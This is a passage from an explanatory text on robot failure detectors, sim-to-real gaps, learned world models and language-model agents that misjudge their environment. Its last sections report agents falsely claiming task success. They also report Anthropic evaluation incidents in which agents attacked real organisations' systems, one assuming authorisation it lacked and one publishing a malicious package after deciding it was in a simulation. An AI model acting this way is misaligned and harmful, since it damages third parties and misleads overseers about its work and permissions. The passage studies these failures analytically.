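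This score summarises all possible alarm thresholds, so a user cannot learn from it how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. That depends on the threshold, which recent detectors usually set by conformal prediction. *Foresight* (2026) uses a level of 0.10 on its real robot. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most about one successful run in ten should trigger an alarm. This rate is the designers' target, and checking whether the detector meets it requires counting alarms in new successful runs.

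Even a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent can be a nuisance. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 runs and the detector catches 8 of these failures. The 90 successful runs produce 9 false alarms, so more than half of the 17 alarms are false. If each run takes two minutes and the robot stops at every alarm, it stops needlessly nearly three times an hour.

Calibration on whole runs also deals with part of the closed-loop problem. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses successful runs held out of training to set a threshold that varies over the course of a run. Each run counts as one example, so it does not matter that successive images resemble one another. An alarm that only stops the robot cannot affect the images that came before it, so the calibration remains valid up to that moment. If the robot backs away and tries again, it may see images that no calibration run contained.

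The threshold is still valid only if the tasks and conditions stay the same. If someone moves the camera, the detector may flag every successful run as unusual, and the operators may switch it off. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether using deliberately altered runs in both training and calibration makes such detectors more reliable under these shifts.

The opposite error is harder to notice. A detector based on features can respond only to what the network represents. If the network gives a road with a pedestrian in fog the same features as an empty road, those features lie close to the training data and the detector raises no alarm. Comparing successive plans may not help either. The arm that reached for a missing bottle in *LIBERO-PRO* was following a familiar movement, so its plans could well have agreed. If these detectors rely only on cameras, they therefore need a check from outside the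 network, such as a force sensor in the gripper that registers whether it is holding anything.

Detectors are also much better at recognising that a run is going wrong than at identifying the type of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a method for classifying failures by type. On a real robot, one version scored 54 per cent under conditions included in its training and 22 per cent under new ones, where guessing would score 20 per cent. Under unfamiliar conditions, a robot should therefore respond to an alarm in a way that is safe for every type of failure its designers consider possible.

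## Training and planning inside a simulated or learned world

Many agents learn or plan inside a model before they act in the world. A robot may practise in a physics simulator for the equivalent of years, or test plans in a *world model*, usually a neural network trained on recordings to predict the results of the robot's actions. No real observations correct the model during this time, so errors can grow over many steps, and the search for a good plan tends to choose plans that look good because of those errors.

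### How errors grow and why planning finds them

Suppose a model predicts a robot's position step by step. Each step adds a new error of up to 1 cm. Any error already present grows by up to a tenth, because a robot that the model puts in a slightly wrong place will also move in a slightly wrong way. After n steps, the error is at most

0.01 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.1 × (1.1ⁿ − 1) metres.

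The bound is 0.16 m after 10 steps and 11.6 m after 50. Making the model twice as accurate at each step halves the bound, but the plan can then run only about seven steps longer before reaching the same bound as before. The growth factor matters more. If errors shrink by a tenth per step, as they might for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the total never exceeds 0.1 m. If they stay the same size, it is at most 0.5 m after 50 steps. These figures are worst cases, since errors in different directions partly cancel. A Kalman filter avoids the growth because it corrects its estimate with every reading, but a planner can't use readings that don't exist yet.

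Choosing between plans causes a different problem, because the planner tends to pick plans that its model overvalues. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all worth exactly 0, and the model's errors in valuing them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will appear to be worth about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, the figure rises to about 3.9, although the chosen plan is still worth 0.

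Planning is still useful if the plans differ in true value. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans appears to be worth about 3.5 but is really worth about 1.8 on average. That is much better than a random choice, though a perfect model would have found a plan worth 2.5.

The damage is greatest when the model is much less accurate for some plans than for others. Suppose 90 of the 100 worthless plans are familiar, with errors of 0.1, and 10 are unfamiliar, with errors of 2. The highest estimate will be about 0.25 among the familiar plans and about 3 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will choose an unfamiliar plan more than 99 times in 100, even though the model is accurate for 90% of the plans.

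### Measuring the gap between a simulator and reality

A hand-built simulator computes motion from equations of physics and draws what the robot's cameras would see. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews how such simulators differ from the world and what engineers do about it. Typical simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid and motors as responding instantly. They seldom model the battery, although a drop in voltage reduces the torque a motor can deliver. They also simplify contact between objects to save computing time, which can produce forces that don't exist in reality. A policy may then score well by exploiting these errors, for example with a grip that holds only in the simulator.

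The review separates the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real surroundings, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well one policy does in each. Only the performance gap has to be small. A robot that moves slowly may do equally well in simulation and in reality because it never reaches the speeds at which the simulation of its motors is inaccurate.

*Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into four parts, each with its own remedy. The simulated dynamics may be wrong, the simulated sensors may be wrong, and training may leave out objects or starting positions that the robot will meet. The definition of success may also be wrong, as when a simulator counts a part as inserted because it reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics would not correct that, so the designer has to identify the gap before changing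 anything.

The most direct remedy for wrong dynamics is to measure the real system, which engineers call *system identification*. They send known commands to the real robot, record its movements, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and delays until the simulator reproduces those movements. They can check the result by replaying other recorded commands in the simulator and averaging the squared distance between the simulated and real states.

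This check covers only the commands in the recordings, and a learning policy will try others. The simulator can also match the recordings with wrong parameters. If the battery was half empty during the measurements and the simulator doesn't model the battery, the fit will compensate for the missing torque with too much friction. A robot with a fresh battery will then overshoot.

If a simulator's equations leave out a mechanism, tuning their parameters won't supply it. Engineers can instead train a network to predict the difference between the simulator's output and the recordings, then add that prediction to the simulator's output. Aljalbout and colleagues list examples for fast drones, soft robot arms and objects in contact. The network reduces errors in conditions the recordings cover, but it has to extrapolate outside them.

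### Varying the simulation at random

*Domain randomisation* leaves the simulator inaccurate but varies it during training, so that the policy has to work in many slightly different worlds. In a well-known early example, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The objects' positions were the only thing the random changes did not affect. On real pictures the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm, which was enough for a robot arm to grasp the objects.

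A range of variation that is too narrow may exclude the real world, while one that is too wide reduces performance, because a policy that cannot infer which world it is in has to suit all of them. Suppose a delivery robot must always be able to stop within 2 m. Its highest safe speed is the square root of 2 × friction coefficient × gravity × stopping distance. The real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.8, which gives 5.6 m/s. A policy that has to be safe for every coefficient from 0.7 to 0.9 can drive at 5.2 m/s. Widening the range to run from 0.2 to 1 lowers the limit to 2.8 m/s, half the safe speed on the real floor. The same trade-off appeared in distributionally robust estimation, where a larger set of distributions made the filter more cautious.

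How much randomising a simulator reduces a policy's performance depends on which quantity varies. Changing the floor's colour has little effect, because the best speed is the same for every colour, but changing its friction alters the best action. A designer can therefore randomise appearance widely but should choose the ranges of physical quantities more carefully. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two ways of choosing them. One starts with a narrow range and widens it as the policy succeeds, and the other estimates the range from recordings of the real robot.

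Randomisation also covers only what the designer thought to vary. If every simulated floor is level, training with many different friction coefficients will not prepare the robot for a ramp.

### Adapting to the real robot while it runs

A robot that can estimate the conditions it is in avoids most of the drawbacks of training across a wide range of simulated conditions. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) gave a four-legged robot this ability with a method they called rapid motor adaptation. In the simulator, the software has access to the friction, the load on the robot's back and the strength of its motors. One network compresses these into a few numbers, and a walking policy learns to use them. The real robot cannot measure most of these quantities, so a second network learns to estimate those numbers from the last half-second of commands and joint movements. If the legs travel farther than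 usual for a given command, the ground is probably slippery. The researchers trained everything in simulation, and the real robot walked over sand, grass and rubble without further training.

This is another estimator with its own model, and it has the usual weaknesses of one. It needs some experience of a surface before it can respond to it. In half a second, the delivery robot, moving at 5.2 metres a second, would travel 2.6 m onto a patch of ice, which is farther than its whole stopping distance. The estimate also can't represent a condition that the simulator never produced. The estimator might label a loose leg "slippery ground" because that was the closest condition in training.

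Another approach mixes simulated and real data. Maddukuri and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms this way in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* and found that adding simulated data improved performance on real tasks by 38 per cent on average, even where the simulation differed noticeably from the real scene. The real data presumably kept the policies from relying on the simulator's errors, so the result supports using simulation to supplement real data more than it supports using simulation alone.

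Work on planning suggests that a simulator does not have to be equally accurate everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues cite one study in which a model that was accurate near good plans beat a uniformly accurate one, and another in which tuning the physical parameters for good control beat using their most likely values. A simulator tuned this way may have a wrong friction coefficient that offsets some other error. It works for the task it was tuned for, but the designer has little reason to trust it for a different one.

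### Estimating when a learned model is guessing

A learned world model typically uses one network to compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and a second network to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. It has no equations for an engineer to inspect. It can cover things nobody can simulate well, such as a spilling liquid, but outside its training data it may predict almost anything.

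The usual way to detect this is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions end up similar where there are plenty of data, but can differ where there are none. The size of the difference is a rough measure of ignorance, which a designer has to separate from randomness in the world. For example, every network may predict that a tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, so their predictions match even though the outcome is uncertain.

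Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate the two with a measure of entropy, which is large when a distribution is spread out. They pool the networks' predictions into one distribution, compute its entropy, and subtract the average entropy of the separate predictions. For two networks whose predictions are bell curves of width σ with centres a distance d apart, their measure comes to

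log( 2 / (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²)) ).

If the centres coincide, the result is 0, however wide the curves are. If the centres are four widths apart, it is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69. Two networks that predict the same position therefore raise no concern, even if each gives an uncertainty of 10 cm. Two networks whose predictions are 4 cm apart do raise concern if each gives an uncertainty of only 1 cm.

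A planner can use such a measure as a penalty. In the example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar plans, suppose the planner lowers each plan's estimated value by twice the model's typical error for that kind of plan. The best unfamiliar plan then has an estimated value of about −0.9, and the best familiar one about 0.05. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan about 20% of the time, or less than 2% of the time if the penalty is three times the error. Two methods from 2020 use this principle: MOPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, and MOReL ends an imagined run with a large loss once the networks disagree too much. Both also reject unfamiliar plans that would have worked, so an agent that always plans with such a penalty may never collect the data needed to improve its model.

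Planning only a short way ahead limits how much errors compound. Under the bound at the start of this section, the error after five steps is at most 6 cm instead of 11.6 m. Janner and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start many short imagined runs from states the agent has visited, so each run begins with no error. But a short plan can miss later consequences. A car at 20 metres a second needs about 29 m to stop on a dry road. If it plans one second ahead, it considers only the next 20 m, and by the time an obstacle enters the plan, it is too late to stop. The agent therefore also needs an estimate of how good or safe the plan's last state is.

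### Blocking actions that lead into the unknown

Seo and colleagues build that estimate into a *safety filter*, which checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it if necessary. The filter gives each latent state z a safety value V. Leaving out a discount factor that they use in training, it satisfies

V(z) = min( margin of z, largest V among the states reachable in one step ),

where the margin is negative if the state is itself a failure. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to. If its V is above a small threshold, the robot goes ahead, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest V.

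The filter can fail because it computes V inside the world model. In one example, a simulated car has to stay out of two regions, but the training images never show it entering one of them. When the model predicts the result of driving into that region, the next image shows the car somewhere safe, as if it had jumped there, so the filter rates the dangerous action as safe.

The solution is to add the ensemble's disagreement, a measure of the model's uncertainty, to the state and count any step where disagreement exceeds a threshold as a failure. Because V is computed backwards from failures, it then also becomes negative in states from which the robot cannot avoid such a step. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on whole runs, the method used for some of the failure detectors in the last section.

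The researchers tested this on a simulated car trained on 1,000 safe runs and no failures. The filter correctly identified 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. A version that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar identified 56 per cent of the unsafe states, because the state after an imagined jump looks ordinary and the error shows in the step from one state to the next. When the researchers loosened the filter's threshold by 0.3, it identified only 43 per cent of the unsafe states.

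In a harder simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives the results, in per cent, over 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
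| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The filter that counted disagreement as a failure had a third fewer failures than the plain filter, but it intervened about five times as often. The filter in the last row uses the total spread of the predictions, which includes ordinary randomness. It had slightly fewer failures still, but the robot left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished. Whether that is worse depends on how bad it is to drop a block. Even with the better filters, about one attempt in five failed.

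Seo and colleagues also had a real robot arm play Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained the world model on 720 recorded runs, 90 of which were failures. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, it fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the plain one. Since all 50 sequences were failures, the replays do not measure how often the filter would interrupt safe actions.

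The calibration limits only false alarms on familiar runs. As Seo and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar run. Predictions on familiar runs can also be wrong. The networks in an ensemble can share an error, as three sensors of one make can, because they are all trained on the same recordings. If the camera in those recordings was 3 cm out of place, the networks' predicted positions will match one another but be 3 cm wrong.

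### Video models as world models

Some recent world models take a picture of the scene and an instruction, and generate video of what the robot would see as it carries the instruction out. An engineer can use such a model to compare policies without running them on a real robot, or a robot can use it to compare plans.

The evidence that these models can rank policies is encouraging. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reports that a video model predicted which of eight versions of a robot policy would do better, a result checked against more than 1,600 real trials. Ranking is easier than predicting a success rate. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring a simulator's usefulness by the correlation between simulated and real scores. If four policies succeed 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time in a video model but 10, 20, 30 and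 40 per cent of the time in reality, the correlation is perfect. An engineer could safely use the simulated scores to choose the best policy, but she would overestimate its success rate by 20 points.

*RoboProbe* (Yang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) checks whether generated scenes obey physics, using 761 videos from five generators. Two people independently looked for five kinds of violation in each video, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. The table shows how often they found each kind, in per cent.

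| Generator | Object moves untouched | Object appears, vanishes or doubles | Object passes through a solid | Robot bends or stretches | Object changes shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 | 38.3 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 39.8 |
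| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 | 66.0 |

The first three models are meant for robotics, and the last two are general video generators. The robotics models have the lower averages, but HunyuanVideo 1.5 most often preserves the shape of the robot's body. The averages understate how many videos contain errors. The robot was deformed in more than half of every generator's videos, leaving aside videos that showed the wrong robot or a human hand.

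Some of these violations would mislead a planner more than others. A slightly stretched arm may not change whether a plan works. An object that moves before the gripper touches it is more serious, because it can make a failed grasp look like a success. A robot that generates many videos and follows the one with the best ending would tend to select videos with this kind of error, for the same reason that the best-looking of 100 worthless plans seems valuable.

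Yang and colleagues also built an automatic detector, RoboProbe, which measures the scene before deciding whether a video contains a violation. To find a deformed robot, for example, it tracks points on each rigid part of the arm and computes how much of their movement can't be explained by shifting and rotating that part. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a video with a violation above one without. RoboProbe averaged 0.894 over the five kinds of violation, and the best general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 0.828. The difference was largest for objects passing through solids, where a violation may last only a few frames. Gemini scored 0.781 on 16 evenly spaced frames and 0.894 when the frames were chosen using geometric measurements.

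For each kind of violation, RoboProbe also flagged between 8 and 18 per cent of real recordings, in which nothing impossible happens. Its thresholds came from the same videos as the results, so the rates could be worse on new videos. Yang and colleagues suggest using the measurements as a reward for training video generators, but training might then exploit the detector's errors and produce videos whose violations it misses.

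A video can also obey the laws of physics and still be a wrong forecast. If the real cup is full but the one in the video is empty, the video may show the robot lifting it at a speed that is plausible for an empty cup but much too fast for the real one.

### Accurate prediction with a poor inner map

A network that predicts well may not have learned how its subject works. This matters to a designer because such knowledge would be a reason to trust the network's predictions in situations missing from the training data.

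Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks learn a map of Manhattan from taxi rides. They trained the kind of network used for language on lists of turns, such as "north, north-west, east", each preceded by a start and a destination. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. A network trained on shortest routes nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

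A network's legal next moves are weak evidence that it tracks the position on the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A tester may have to look many moves ahead to tell whether a network distinguishes two positions.

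They therefore tested pairs of routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination. The same continuations are possible after both routes, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones for each. On a scale where the true map scores 1, a network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's routes, it included streets with impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers.

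In practice, the shortest-route network handled detours poorly. Without detours, 99 per cent of its rides were valid, but this fell to 69 per cent when the researchers replaced 1 per cent of its turns with other legal turns. For the network trained on random wanderings, 97 per cent of rides were still valid with half the turns replaced.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reply that tests of behaviour cannot distinguish a bad map from a good one on which the network has lost its place. They examined the internal signals of the network trained on random wanderings and could read the taxi's position from them with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they changed the signal to that of another intersection, the network usually chose a turn that was correct for that intersection, so it was using the signal. The network also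 represented most of the streets internally.

The researchers trace the illegal turns to the position signal. The network packs thousands of intersections into a small space, so their signals overlap. The correct signal weakens when the ride is already long and the destination is still far away, which hardly ever happened in training, and a wrong signal can then take over. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the score for pairs of routes rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

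This is the distinction the lunar lander's software failed to make between a wrong terrain model and a wrong altitude, and here too the remedy depends on which one is wrong. The reply does not hold for the networks trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13 to 17 per cent of intersections from those networks with the same reliability, although the networks had learned the general direction of the destination. Even with a good map and the strengthened signal, the better network still failed on 28 per cent of rides with frequent hostile detours.

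*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary motion had learned Newton's mechanics. The network learned from simulated orbits to predict the positions of planets, and did so accurately even for new solar systems. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. A few examples should have been enough if the network had learned Newton's mechanics. But its predicted forces were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble the law of gravity and changed with the sample of solar systems.

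One reason may be that the original task could be done without computing forces. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a regular path that a network could predict from its shape alone, much as Kepler did before Newton. The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits accurately without learning the law of gravity. It does not show whether harder training data, such as planets that disturb one another, would have forced the network to learn something closer to the law.

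### When an agent must contain a world model

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It shows that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. The paper presents this as an answer to Brooks, who held that robots could do without such models.

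The theorem concerns goals that consist of up to n steps in a given order, such as "fetch the key, then open the door". It assumes that for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

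√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives a procedure for doing this. The questioner offers the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. A competent agent picks the way that is more likely to succeed, so its choice reveals which is more probable. By varying the alternatives, the questioner can narrow down P, much as one can find out what odds a gambler believes in by offering a series of bets.

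For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate models. In a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

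The bound is much weaker for rare events, such as the accidents a designer often most needs the model to include. If an action goes wrong once in a hundred times, the error for goals of 51 steps can be 2 percentage points, twice the actual probability. So an agent may satisfy the theorem without having learned whether the action never goes wrong or does so three times in a hundred.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent does not need a model if its goal depends only on the immediate result of its next action. Brooks's simplest robots, which respond to each sensor reading as it arrives, are close to this case, so the theorem is not evidence against their design.

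Several of the theorem's conditions seldom hold for a robot. The world must have finitely many states and fixed probabilities, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of the state. The original theorem shows that someone could extract the model's information from the agent's choices, but not whether the agent uses the model to plan.

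The theorem and the taxi experiments are compatible. The theorem assumes an agent that succeeds at a wide range of goals, and the network trained on shortest routes did not, since replacing one turn in a hundred spoiled nearly a third of its rides. Predicting the usual next step well is much easier than reaching many goals from many starting points. The experiments also suggest that training on random wanderings can narrow this gap, since networks trained that way learned far more of the map than those trained only on efficient routes.

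The theorem guarantees that an agent has a model of the environment in which it is competent. A robot that learned to reach thousands of goals in a simulator must therefore contain an accurate model of the simulator, including unrealistic features such as rigid limbs, motors that respond instantly and a battery that never runs down.

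## Language-model agents that misread their surroundings

A robot trained in a simulator may act in the real world as though it were still in the simulator. Some software agents have made this mistake too. In 2026, during security tests that their designers thought were sealed off, AI agents reached real companies' computers, and two of the agents wrote in their working notes that the computers were simulated.

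A *language-model agent* is a program built around a language model, a network trained to continue text. The model reads a task, then calls software tools and reads their output until it marks the task as finished.

### The perception loop in software

The agent observes tool outputs, files, web pages and messages. Its state consists of the task-relevant facts about files, accounts and people, including which of them it is allowed to interact with. Its model is split between the *context* and the network's parameters. The context is the running text that the language model reads at every step, including the instructions, earlier outputs and the agent's own notes. The parameters hold the rest of the model, such as a tendency to expect a file to contain what it contained ten minutes ago.

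Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe this loop in the notation that engineers use for robots with a partial view of the world. The agent holds a belief b and takes an action a, the world moves to a state s, and the agent receives the observation

o = Z(s, b, a).

In a Kalman filter, a reading depends on the state and the noise. What a language-model agent takes in also depends partly on what it already believes. One survey sorts agents' errors into five types: reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. According to the survey, an error at one stage can spread through many later steps.

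Unlike a robot, a typical language-model agent lacks what the tests in the earlier sections need. It has no sensor model, so it has no record of how often a search tool misses a match or how quickly a web page goes out of date. It doesn't commit to a prediction before reading an output, so there is no residual to test. It also doesn't calculate its uncertainty. Anyone can ask it for a probability, but the answer may depend on how the conversation is going.

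Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example from one of the security tests. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replayed a run up to a chosen point and asked the agent how likely it was that its target was real. It answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead in that case, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent, although it had received no new evidence.

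### Acting on old information

*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) changes which of an agent's commands work, without notice, and counts how often the agent still tries one that has stopped working. Qwen 3.6 27B averaged 3.67 such calls per task, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 2.33 and Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.93. When the test combined this change with its other difficulties, Sonnet 5's average rose to 5.32. Some models made fewer of these calls only because they gave up early, so a low count isn't always a good sign.

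Giving the agent a memory cut Qwen's stale calls to 2.05 per task and Gemini's to 0.44, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76. This helps if the agent records that a command has stopped working, but does harm if the memory preserves the old list.

Agents react to changes in their environment. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed 20 models through 18 changing environments. Agents averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task before a change, 12.70 on the first task it affected, and 11.21 by the fourth. The count includes failed calls, so some of the increase may come from agents repeating commands that no longer worked rather than examining their surroundings. The models also differed in how often they consulted their earlier records. Four models made between 13 and 14 calls per task to the current environment, but GPT-5.4 looked up its earlier records 0.14 times per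 task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times.

A reading can also go stale within a single task. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) isolates this case in a set of 40 questions. The agent reads a file containing altered text, and the test then immediately restores the original. The false text stays in the agent's context, where it looks like any current observation. A Kalman filter would give an old reading less and less weight, but old text in a context isn't given less weight unless somebody adds a way to do that.

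An agent may not use the right information even when it has it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system gave the agent the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, and the agent acted on it in 30. Better retrieval hardly changed this. The lander Odysseus had a different problem, because its good lidar data never reached its filter.

The same work tested several memory systems by feeding them outdated records. A system that used a language model to extract facts did more harm than one that used rigid text patterns, because the language model accepted many outdated records that the patterns rejected. The difference is only suggestive, since the harm was not statistically significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons, but it fits the trade-off already seen in the tolerant radio receiver.

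Whether an agent uses a fact also depends on where it appears in the context. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests whether agents check a changed environment before reusing past experience. It finds that they use documentation attached to the task message but largely neglect documentation in the standing instructions or a tool's description. It also cites an experiment in which moving useful information from the environment into the task prompt raised first-attempt success from about 56 to 76 per cent. These agents seem to weight information by its position, even though position is a poor guide to whether the information is true.

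### Claiming success without looking

To tell whether a task is finished, an agent has to judge whether the world now matches the request. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with the contents of the databases they were meant to change. On AppWorld, a set of simulated errands in personal apps, agents had announced success in 75.8 per cent of the failures. The figure covers only agents designed to signal completion.

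Suppose such an agent succeeds at 80 tasks in 100 and reports success on all 80, but also on about 15 of the 20 it fails. About 84 per cent of its reports of success (80 of 95) are then true. A user who ignored the reports would already expect 80 per cent of tasks to succeed, so a report of success is very weak evidence that the agent completed the task.

More reasoning did not help. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that works through problems at length before answering, had the highest false-success rate, 79 per cent, in a second set of tests, and its reasoning tended to justify its claims of success instead of checking them. False-success rates were higher on easier tasks, because agents declared them finished after a brief look. In AppWorld, some agents read the data, changed nothing and reported that they had made the change.

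Coding agents in ordinary use have the same fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a review of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 per cent of the misaligned behaviour that reviewers found. Because that is a share of the misaligned behaviour, it doesn't show how many sessions contained an inaccurate self-report. For robots, *From Language to Action* (2026) compared language models' belief that they had completed a task with the actual state of a simulated world and found a discrepancy large enough to matter in practice. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded every time but took 30 to 150 seconds per request, which is too slow for a robot that has to react.

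Agents that operate a computer through pictures of its screen can fail earlier, by not finding the button or icon they need. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can locate named buttons and icons in the crowded windows of professional software. The best model at the time found 18.9 per cent of them. By November 2025, Google was reporting 72.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The test scores single clicks, but an agent that sees the next screen can often correct a wrong click. Wrong clicks are dangerous when they lead to a screen much like the expected one, such as a save dialogue open on the wrong folder, because the agent may not notice the mistake.

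### Seven runs that left the test

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The assessment of 9 September added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs. In each run, the agent had to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. The prompts told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. No prompt specified which systems were in scope.

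The July account attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that inference, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements alone. Those statements also differed a good deal from one another.

After more than 1,800 actions against its intended target, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It did not claim to be in a simulation, and it wrote in its notes that the website and its users were real. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site and the names matched. When researchers replayed the run and asked the model whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it admitted every time that nobody had.

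The model was wrong about whether it had permission, a part of the state that it almost never examined. In replays of the unaltered run, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old left this at 67 per cent, as expected if the model already took the company to be real. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without changing anything. A note from the operator reduced it to zero.

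Claude Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Early on, it had noticed that a site's defences looked like the real internet, and wrote that if this was the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then rejected that possibility because it did not recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and because it took the 2026 date on the systems as a sign of staging. It then published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors.

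Anthropic tested whether the evidence was ambiguous by showing each tool output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled about 1 per cent as real, described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. This comparison measures the belief term in Lin and colleagues' observation function.

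Some difference between the two figures would be reasonable, because the agent had been given a strong reason to expect a simulation and the separate copies had not. A perfect replica of the internet would also produce the same outputs as the internet, so more realistic pages could not settle the matter, just as more altimeter readings could not distinguish a constant fault from lower ground. But an agent that cannot tell the replica from the internet has no grounds for certainty. Suppose that abandoning the exercise does 1 unit of harm and attacking a real company does 1,000. At a 5 per cent chance that the company is real, the expected harm of going ahead is 50 units, and at 1 per cent it is still 10. Both are greater than the harm of abandoning the exercise, so the model should have stopped even after revising its estimate.

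The model's stated view also changed without new evidence. Shortly after it chose its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88 per cent of its answers to the researchers' questions. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package. Later, when the software replaced the older part of the context with a summary, the figure rose to about 40 per cent.

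A further experiment suggests that a more accurate picture of the world would not have been enough to prevent the incident. When Anthropic inserted signs that the target was real just before the model committed to the action, the share of replays in which the model said the target was real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic attributes the incident to biased reasoning and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Its attempts to read the model's beliefs from internal signals found only weak hints of unspoken doubt.

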